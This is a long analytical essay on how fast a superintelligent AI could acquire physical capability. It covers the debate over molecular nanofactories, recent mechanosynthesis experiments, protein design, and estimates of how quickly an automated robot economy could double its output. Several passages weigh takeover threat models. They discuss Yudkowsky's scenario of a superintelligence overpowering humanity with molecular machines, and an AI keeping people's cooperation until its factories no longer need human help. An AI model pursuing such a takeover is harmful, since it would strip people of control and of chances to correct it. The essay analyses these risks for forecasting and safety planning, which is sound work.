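The lack of a known route to a nanofactory doesn't count against the claim that physics permits one. But anyone who claims that a given AI could build one has to explain how it would make the first one, or argue that it would find a way that people haven't.

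### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, thought chemistry ruled such machines out. In a 2001 article he raised two problems. Many neighbouring atoms move during a reaction, so a machine would need many fingers to control them, and the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one might not come off where the machine needed it.

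*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley criticised. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are held in place by their bonds to neighbouring atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

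Smalley accepted the point about enzymes but replied to Drexler that enzymes work in water, and that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. A machine that relied on enzymes therefore could not build a radio or a laser, he argued, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had described.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. It would bring molecules together at the right place and angle, and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He expected this to work about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had said that an engineer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or choose another product.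 Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few combinations would work reliably.

Drexler was right that the objection about fingers did not apply to his design, though the objection that the list of reactions is too short is harder to answer. A nanofactory doesn't need most chemical reactions, but it needs enough reliable ones to make all its own parts, and only experiments can show whether there are enough.

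### Heat, friction and surfaces

In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and no obvious breach of physical law. He objects that very small machines work under such different conditions from large ones that scaled-down gears and rods are a poor choice.

One difference is that heat makes every part shake. If a part resists movement like a spring of stiffness s, its typical displacement is

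σ = √(kT/s)

where k is again Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the width of an atom. If the arm were a hundred times softer, its tip would move by 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom. This is why Drexler wants stiff materials, and why he doesn't expect his water-based printer to position small molecules accurately.

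Jones accepts that *Nanosystems* handles this calculation correctly for a single arm. In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he points out that the arm's supports would shake too, and asks for simulations of a whole machine at a realistic temperature. His other challenges include:

- **Surfaces.** Designers assume that a part will keep its shape if its atoms have the right number of bonds and the bonds are not too strained. In experiments, the atoms on a clean surface often rearrange themselves. Some small diamond clusters end up with a coating like graphite.
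- **Friction.** In cases where Jones could compare the book's estimates of friction with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Friction would heat the machine, which would make its surfaces less stable.
- **The motor.** *Nanosystems* gives an ingenious outline of an electric motor but does not specify its materials or the position of each atom.
- **The intake.** A nanofactory must take in raw materials while keeping out water and oxygen almost perfectly. Drexler's supporters point to the pumps in cell membranes, but these are flexible and do not need to select the right particle every time.

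Advocates have a partial reply on sticking and friction. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that Feynman suggested running tiny bearings without lubricant in 1959, and that Drexler analysed in 1987 how a bearing's symmetry could reduce friction. This shows that the designers knew about the problem, but it does not supply the complete motor or the simulations that Jones asked for. Jones compared his list to a referee's report that would reject a $50 million research proposal but award $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants to return in two years.

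Jones also doubts an inference behind the whole programme. As his article *The future of nanotechnology* describes it, Drexler reasoned that living things do remarkably well with soft materials and no designer, so engineers with better materials should do much better. Like a dominance argument, this holds only if the materials are better for the task in question. Diamond is much stronger than protein, but cells use random motion to carry molecules around and flexible molecules that change shape to produce movement. A stiff material loses some of these advantages. Jones expects more from machines that copy the cell's methods in synthetic materials.

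### The National Academies' finding

The US Congress asked a committee of the National Academies whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reports that it could, and that industry already used it to make simple ones. The committee added a broader question about factories that build complex products with molecular precision.

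The committee concluded that the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It acknowledged that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, and Open Philanthropy notes that it identified no specific flaw in his calculations. But it had few experiments to compare them with. It also observed that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to build it.

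The committee compared the work to Tsiolkovsky's calculations about space travel and to studies of space elevators. Rockets have reached space but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparisons don't favour either side. But Tsiolkovsky's result depended mainly on exhaust speed and tolerated some error in that figure, whereas a nanofactory has to be fast, efficient and accurate at the same time.

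Accuracy is especially hard to achieve because there are so many steps. Even with one failure per million steps, the chance that a million steps all succeed is only 37%. Factories avoid this problem by checking parts and removing bad ones, so a nanofactory would need to do the same or keep working with faulty parts.

Other reviewers also failed to settle the matter. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, but Open Philanthropy points out that the Society gave the subject little space and seemed to be discussing the machines in *Engines of Creation*. Open Philanthropy's interviewees generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, though some doubted particular parts of it.

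The committee's finding leaves the doubling time of under three hours with much weaker support than the general idea of building with molecular precision. It does not refute a lower bound, though, because performance that nobody can predict might turn out to be excellent.

### Placing atoms by force

In 1990, IBM researchers published an image of their company's name spelled out in individual atoms. About fifteen years later, the physicist Philip Moriarty commented on Jones's blog that nobody had demonstrated even one mechanosynthetic step of the kind described in *Nanosystems*.

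A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has since reported several. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the electric current between them. In the inverted version, a flat silicon chip moves over a surface that has tall molecules standing on it. Each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a chemical tool.

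*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing a pair of carbon atoms on a silicon chip. The tool that carried the pair had three legs and a rigid cage, with the carbon atoms at the top, protected by an iodine atom. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to prepare a site, then used a voltage to take the iodine off the tool. They set the voltage to zero and pushed the chip toward the tool until a carbon atom bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip away, the bond between the carbon and the cage broke and the pair stayed on the chip.

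| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 4 K | 27 of 32 |

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced the germanium atom in the tool's cage with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K.

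These results answer part of Smalley's case, because carbon atoms came off the tool at the chosen place, in a vacuum, without enzymes or water. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on a cryonics website that is sympathetic to Drexler, seems right to conclude that in these limited systems fat and sticky fingers were design problems, not fundamental barriers. Smalley's doubt about the number of reliable reactions remains, because the company has demonstrated only a few: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding pairs of carbon atoms.

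The experiments are also very far from factory production. The largest carbon pattern contained 18 atoms, and the longest chain had four. Each carbon transfer used up a tool, and the researchers took a new image after every 50-picometre advance, whereas Drexler's devices would perform a million operations a second. The chance of getting all four steps in the table right the first time is about 70%, and a sequence of a hundred steps at 93% each would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Even the perfect score at 77 K doesn't rule out a 3% failure rate, since a tool that failed that often would still succeed a hundred times in a row about once in twenty tries. Researchers can, however, find mistakes with the microscope, and in some cases they removed a stray silicon atom with another tool.

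The experiments also haven't tested Jones's worry about heat. By the formula above, a part shakes only about a ninth as much at 4 K as at room temperature, and half as much at 77 K. The build surface was silicon, so the results also provide little evidence about diamond. In the discussion around *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, one commenter recalls that Freitas and Merkle's work on diamond eventually petered out because its surfaces were too difficult to work with. Both men co-wrote the new silicon papers. These papers are all preprints from one company, and whether independent groups can replicate the results is still an open question.

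### What protein design adds

Researchers have made more progress with soft machines. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape determined largely by their order. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature. In 2022 his laboratory reported designed protein rings and axles that fitted together as planned, though no fuel powered their rotation. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

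The work has also become commercial. The anonymous newsletter *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) reported in June that a new company would develop small designed proteins that target a large family of cell receptors. It also noted new rules for folding DNA into chosen shapes faster and with fewer failures.

This progress makes the early part of Drexler's route more credible, because his printer would need designed molecules that assemble themselves. It supports the later part much less. Designed proteins are still soft and work in water, so they do not show how to move to dry, rigid machinery.

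### Can a contested technology be a minimum?

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a superintelligence uses molecular machines to overpower humanity, and called it his "lower bound". The reasoning is that a smarter mind would do at least as well as the best plan he could think of.

This dominance argument works only if the plan would work, which depends on whether molecular machines can do what the scenario requires. A superintelligence might succeed with a different plan, but the bound would then need other evidence. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the machines are feasible, and an 80% chance that a given AI could build them if they are, this argument supports the bound with only 48% confidence.

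A technology whose performance experts could not predict is a poor choice for a lower bound, though a safety planner can still reasonably take the scenario seriously. The commenter who recalled the work on diamond was glad that Yudkowsky's 2025 book had dropped his long-standing focus on exotic nanotechnology as the main threat.

### The fallback argument

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* tries to support the conclusion without relying on Drexler's design. Its author thinks something close to rigid molecular machinery is probably possible, because so many designs are possible that an argument against all of them would have to be very strong. If such machinery is impossible, an AI could engineer living things to build and run large machines. If that fails too, it could use ordinary robots in factories that make more robots and factories.

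The table sets out what each option has in its favour. Growing a thousandfold takes ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024.

| Option | Main evidence | Suggested doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid molecular factories | Calculations and a few laboratory reactions | Under 3 hours | About 28 hours |
| Engineered organisms | Animals and other living things that multiply quickly | 1 to 3 days | 10 to 30 days |
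| Robot factories | Existing factories, which still need people | About 5 weeks | About 50 weeks |

Each fallback relies on more familiar technology but gives a slower result. The doubling times are uncertain. The figure for organisms comes from animals that nobody has engineered to do industrial work. The five-week figure for robot factories is one author's estimate, and a commenter's guess for a machine shop that copies most of its own equipment is about five years.

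The argument is stronger for having several options, because only one has to work. Someone who is 30% confident in the first, 60% in the second and 95% in the third should be at least 95% confident that one of them is feasible. But that 95% applies only to growth at the speed of robot factories, not to what an AI could do in a few days.

One reply in the discussion gives a good reason to think the difference matters, although the essay's title suggests it hardly does. Robot factories need mines, buildings and transport, which people would notice. An AI that depended on them would have to keep people's cooperation until the factories could run without human help. People might then get two or three chances to correct a mistake, but they might get none if the AI could do everything in a closet.

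The step to engineered organisms is the most open to challenge. Several commenters argue that living things are not strong enough evidence for it. Fruit flies multiply quickly, but industry would need either millions of fly-sized objects that could join together without producing too much waste heat, or flies far more sophisticated than any that exist. One defender suggests giving synthetic flies microwave antennae so that a central AI could control them. The flies would then not need to be intelligent themselves, but no fly has ever grown such antennae. Another commenter sees no obvious way for synthetic biology to make computer chips. Smalley similarly listed materials that living things can't produce.

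The essay has an answer to Smalley, which is that people are living things and make silicon, steel and copper. An organism can therefore produce industrial materials by building furnaces and factories, even if its cells cannot produce them directly. But people take nearly two decades to grow up, and they rely on a worldwide economy for their tools. No known organism both multiplies in days, as flies do, and runs an industry, as people do, so the doubling time of one to three days needs a design to support it, as Drexler's does.

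## How fast an automated economy could grow with known methods

Robot factories are the slowest fallback in *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, but they need the fewest inventions. People already know how to mine ore, make steel, generate electricity and assemble machines. Governments publish figures on what each industry uses, so we can calculate how quickly industry could copy itself if machines did all the work.

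Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates this growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays. He assumes that AIs can do any work people do, including physical work through robots, but need not be cleverer than people. He also assumes at first that no other technology improves. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, rather than every few decades as it does today. A superintelligence with the same resources could use the same methods, so by the dominance argument this rate would be a lower bound on what it could achieve.

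### Input-output tables and von Neumann's growth rate

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, include electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover about 400 industries and describe the economy in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

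The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. As a simple example, take an economy with only steelworks and machine shops, which use the same kind of machine. In a steelworks, each machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. In a machine shop, each machine uses 5 tonnes of steel a year to make one new machine. Nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything.

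Suppose there are 90 machines to divide between the two industries:

| Machines in steelworks | Machines in machine shops | Steel made in a year | New machines in a year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75 | 150 tonnes | 30, because steel runs short | 33% |
| 30 | 60 | 300 tonnes | 60 | 67% |
| 45 | 45 | 450 tonnes | 45, with steel left over | 50% |

The economy grows fastest when a third of its machines are in steelworks. If new machines start work at once and are split between the two industries in the same proportions, growth compounds continuously at about 67% a year. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate (0.693/0.667), or just over a year. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 57% and the doubling time would rise to about 15 months.

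With 400 industries the calculation has the same form:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists every industry's output, Ax is what the industries use up in production, and Dx is what replaces their worn-out equipment. K is the equipment and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, so gKx is what goes into new capacity when every industry grows at the rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g that solves the equation without a negative output for any industry.

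### Doubling in about a year

Binder includes the robots and computers that replace workers among the goods the economy must produce. He prices a robot body at $30,000. Humanoid robots often cost several times as much today, but factories make them only in small numbers, and their parts are much the same as a car's. A robot that works all 8,760 hours of the year in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work, so it pays for itself in six weeks. For the computers, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that 10^15 calculations a second are enough to match a brain. By that estimate, an eight-chip server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace more than a hundred workers.

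The table gives the doubling times that follow from his growth rates. Each row adds a cost to the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Present operating hours | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
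| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. Real economies grow much more slowly because they have a limited number of workers. Extra factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy growing at the maximum rate would also produce a different mix of goods and services. Machinery would rise from about 1% of US output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%.

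Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and found similar rates, so the result is not peculiar to the American economy.

Construction delays slow growth because an unfinished factory produces nothing. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for about half the construction time. The table assumes that this delay averages six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If the averages were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, output would still double in about 18 months with round-the-clock work, not counting the extra mining and energy costs.

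### Getting below a year

A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy could grow if factories stopped using methods designed for human workers. Factories would no longer need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. Binder is most confident about this change, which by itself would bring the doubling time to nine or ten months.

Factories could also go back to older methods. For seventy years, American industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery, which raised output per worker but more than halved the von Neumann growth rate. When robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery could be the better choice. Equipment could also be less durable, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. With these changes, Binder's central estimate of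 the doubling time is four to eight months.

He considers some of these estimates uncertain, especially how much cheaper short-lived equipment could be. Construction delays would also limit the gain from better machines. If every new machine in the toy economy took two years to install, the economy would double in about two years instead of one. If all its machines were also ten times as productive, it would double in about nine months, compared with five weeks without the delay.

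### Why the first doubling is slower

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and hardly any general-purpose robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Generation grows more slowly than the other essential industries because it is already large and each new power station needs a lot of equipment. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

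This model keeps consumption at or above its present level while industry expands. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for their parts would save a few months at most, because much of what exists is housing or is still in use.

Growth depends surprisingly little on the initial investment. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into a separate automated industry. If they put in only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years, because the industry soon pays for its own expansion.

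For an AI that starts from today's economy, the lower bound is therefore closer to doubling electricity generation within about four years than to doubling everything within one. Even the four-year figure assumes that the AI and robot designs are ready on the first day and that investors start redirecting their money immediately.

### How fast could an energy system copy itself?

The methods so far all come from factories that exist or once existed. Binder also considers how much decades of engineering could improve energy production without molecular manufacturing. He chose energy because it limits growth more than any other industry in his tables. With present solar panels, the power industry takes about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as went into building it. The machine-tool industry takes only about a month to make as many machine tools as went into building it.

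The energy payback time T is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, T is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than 1/T, or 10% a day, even if nothing else limits its growth. Its output would take at least 10 × ln 2 days, or about seven days, to double.

Thermodynamics limits how cheap materials can become, because turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy. This minimum, the Gibbs free energy of the change, is about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram for steel and 29 for aluminium. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Other metals leave more room for improvement in theory. Copper from sulphide ores has no positive minimum, because burning off the sulphur releases more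 energy than freeing the metal takes. But producing a tonne of copper also takes energy to dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock.

Little energy can be saved in making each kilogram of steel or aluminium, so Binder's design uses less material. His solar panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, with light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Machines would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. It would last one year instead of the usual 25, which is enough if the whole system doubles every few weeks. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it takes little more than a day to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

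Storing the power overnight and sending it 1,000 km takes far more energy than making the film:

| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Time to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to cover losses | 0.15 megajoules | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and the 1,000 km line | 0.57 megajoules | 6.6 days |
| Iron-air batteries | 0.17 megajoules | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 megajoules | 10.4 days |

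If industry could make every material at its thermodynamic minimum, the total would still be 3.4 days.

The factories that make these parts take energy to build as well. In a slow economy this hardly matters, because a smelter spreads the cost over decades of production. In an economy that grows at a rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old, so at 10% a day it has had ten days to repay what went into it. Binder estimates how long each of 36 processes must run before as much energy has passed through it as its plant took to build. For an aluminium smelter the answer is about 16 days. Adding them up gives a payback time that rises with the growth rate:

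T = 10.4 + 154g

with T in days and g per day. At the fastest possible growth g equals 1/T, which gives a rate of 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. The time it takes to process the materials and build the factories raises it to about 16 days, if all the production happens in one place. Transport would lengthen this, but Binder finds that even a delay of twelve days at every link in the supply chain would leave it at no more than about a month.

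These numbers are rough. Perovskite, the light-absorbing material in the panels, is not yet used on a large scale, and nobody has run the batteries' catalyst for longer than hundreds of hours. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the size of the factories and how long they would take to build. Many of the factories in its estimates are several times lighter per unit of output than today's. With factories as heavy as today's, Binder gets a doubling time of about a month, not counting construction delays.

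### A ceiling on growth

Of the two main results of the series, the doubling time of about a year is based on everything that industry needs, so an economy could grow that fast if the premises hold. The 16-day doubling time is based only on what the energy system needs, so growth with this design could be no faster than that and might be far slower.

In the toy economy, a machine takes a year to make another machine, which alone would limit growth to 100% a year. The machine shops also need steel, which lowers the maximum to 67%. Similarly, an economy with Binder's solar film would still need robots, chips and vehicles. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow its growth much, but finds it plausible that making complicated products would. In his tables, for an economy that uses present methods but does without the offices and other things that serve human workers, even free energy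 would cut the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half.

The calculation shows only that a shortage of energy need not prevent industry from doubling in weeks. Someone would have to do the same kind of calculation for robots and chips before "weeks" could serve as a lower bound.

### Robots, machine shops and living things

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides the process into three stages:

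1. **AI-directed human labour.** AIs watch people work, advise them and reorganise whole companies. Better workers, better management and more people in manual jobs might raise output about tenfold.
2. **Robot factories.** Robots replace people and make more robots. At first their number doubles in roughly a year.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

Forethought reaches the one-year figure in two ways. US manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so they would need about two years to reproduce them, and AI management might speed this up. Separately, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months, but building new factories quickly adds costs that lengthen the payback time. These results fit Binder's but are not fully independent of his, because Forethought credits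 him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

The later speed-up comes from experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. If robots became half as expensive after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. As in Yudkowsky's example of ever-faster computers, production would become infinite in a finite time, here six years, so the pattern has to break down at some point. Forethought uses biology to estimate the limit. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

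Forethought treats these times as an upper bound on speed, but an existence proof can't set one, because something faster may still be possible.

The engineer Carl Feynman starts from a smaller system in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). His "Autofac" would be a metal shed about a metre wide, full of small robot arms and machine tools that an AI in a distant data centre controls. He estimates that a machinist needs about a year to make all the equipment in a machine shop. Tools a fifth of the usual size have a fifth as far to move, so they work five times as fast. A robot that never rests saves another factor of four, but he doubles the time because it would be clumsier than a person:

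1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

Not everything shrinks this well. Electric motors and ovens have to be larger in proportion, and he thinks a steel mill has a fairly large minimum size.

The Autofac also can't make its own electronics. Each copy needs a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, with chips, lubricant and other parts from ordinary factories. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs in the Canadian Arctic after three years. They would need a billion starter packs, so the factories that make the packs would have to expand just as fast. One reader objected that Feynman underestimated how much of the total effort goes into these parts. Feynman agreed that they are far more valuable per kilogram than steel, and said that the project would take many years of work. His five-week doubling time therefore applies only to the easier part of an economy.

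| What multiplies | Doubling time | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria and algae | Hours | Good growing conditions |
| Fruit flies | Days | Food from other organisms |
| Autofacs | About 5 weeks | Electronics and other parts from ordinary factories |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Food from other organisms |
| Industry with 2017 US methods | About a year | AIs and robots that can do all the work |

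Only the last row describes a system that makes everything an industrial economy needs, including its own chips. Factories have automated parts of this process before. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a Japanese plant, opened in 1981, where robots made other robots almost without human help, though its planned staff still included about 100 supervisors. A plant like this doesn't include the mines, steelworks and chip factories that supply it.

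### If some work still needs people

A one-year doubling time requires machines to do all the work, including repairs in mines and adjustments to faulty equipment. But Binder argues that a few exceptions would make little difference. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At 14 months per doubling, that growth would take about five years, and he expects machines to be doing the remaining task by then.

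A model by the economists Jones and Tonetti gives reason for more caution, because in it the weakest link limits total output, however good machines become at everything else. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 while machines kept improving, private businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Binder's answer works if almost anyone can learn the remaining task, but less well if the task takes ten years to learn, as repairing the most complex chip-making machines might.

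Even so, economists who accept full automation as a premise expect much faster growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* adds that even partial automation could cause a short surge in growth if it happened within about ten years.

### Chips, metals and oil

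One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, because the chip industry is so complicated and has such long lead times that even massive spending might not be enough to double it every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that more factories can make up for slow ones. He also said that he had not looked at the question in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables.

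Binder tests the cost of chips more thoroughly than how long it takes to expand their production. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in just over two years at present operating hours. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so replacing a worker could take even more. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase in the computing required could slow growth sharply, though he expects the slowdown to be brief.

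Most metals are a smaller problem. Mining is only about 1% of US output, and iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is scarcer. Miners now work ore that is about 0.5% copper, and an economy ten times as large would have to use ore at about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are dispersed through the minerals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

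Oil would run short first. Building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Binder calculates that an economy powered by nuclear energy, or by solar panels with four hours of storage, would double in about 17 or 18 months with round-the-clock work, not counting construction delays. One reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, and Binder agreed.

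This weakens Binder's headline figure. In the table of doubling times, the 12-month row for costlier mining and energy is supposed to cover the switch to clean power, but his separate calculation for clean power gives a longer time. Binder says that an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, so two years is the safer figure for a lower bound that also avoids the climate damage from fossil fuels.

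### Would people reinvest and permit it?

Fast growth also requires reinvesting most of the output in factories. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both output and consumption would double every 20 months. He expects competition to push reinvestment higher. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice as much industry after two years.

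A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that automated factories could grow regardless of what consumers want, and that rival states in an arms race could always use more output. The first replied that this was a very specific scenario, not the normal course of an economy. Both have a point, but they are discussing different claims. Factories can grow without consumer demand, but only if someone, such as their owners, wants them to.

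Binder argues that a ban on the robots would have to hold everywhere to be effective. If one US state forbids them, the factories move to a neighboring state, and if the United States forbids them while China doesn't, China soon has a far larger industry. This makes a worldwide ban hard to maintain. The argument is weaker evidence that growth would be fast, because a small country that welcomed robots would still need chips and machine tools from countries that might refuse to sell them.

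### What economists expect

Economists forecast growth much slower than annual doubling. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots able to help in any home or factory. The economists predicted GDP growth of 3.5% a year, which would double GDP in 20 years. RAND, a research organisation, used a growth model and found that widespread use of AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points.

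Neither was a reply to Binder, and both measure GDP, which counts output in dollars. If robots made steel a hundred times cheaper, the tonnes of steel could multiply while steel's share of GDP shrank. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell even says that real GDP "is not a quantity". Binder therefore does not try to convert his results into GDP.

That can't explain the whole gap between 20 years and one. Binder says that a forecast of slow growth is in effect a forecast that full automation won't happen. The survey is some evidence against this, because its respondents were asked to assume very capable machines and still expected modest growth. But the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and it covered only "most" tasks. Economists who expect slow adoption, or expect that AI still won't be able to do some tasks, could give the same answer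 without disputing Binder's arithmetic. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is correct, but it doesn't change the lower bound. An input-output table can show how fast factories could multiply, but it contains no information about when AI will be able to run them or whether governments will let it.

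In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu try to judge the likelihood of explosive growth, which they define as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%. Doubling every 14 months would mean growth of about 80% a year, though in physical output. They warn against high confidence because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed.

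## Where more intelligence stops helping

Binder's automated economy needs machines that can do what people do, but they don't have to be smarter than people. Many other claims about superintelligence depend on how much more a smarter machine could achieve. On some tasks, called low-ceiling tasks, even unlimited intelligence can do little better than people or simple methods.

More intelligence doesn't help at noughts and crosses, because people can already play it perfectly. It also doesn't help with tasks that are too hard for anyone. Small errors may grow too fast to predict the outcome, the calculation may be too long, the necessary information may not exist, or an experiment may take a fixed amount of time.

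### Errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, illustrates this with an example from pinball. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces off them. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

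Suppose two balls head for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. If its radius is R, the angles differ by at least d/R (in radians), and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time the balls have travelled a distance L to the next disk, the gap between them has grown to at least

d × 2L/R

If the disks have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's predicted position by five. A player who knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, has an error of 10^-10 × 5^12 metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one. AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, however good its cameras and machinery.

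The exact number is doubtful. AI Impacts relies on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to rule out anything better than atomic precision, but the principle allows much greater precision for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, it would allow a starting error as small as about 6 × 10^-18 metres, and the same arithmetic gives about 22 bounces. This correction supports the main point, because knowing the ball's starting position some 17 million times more precisely would gain the player only ten more bounces.

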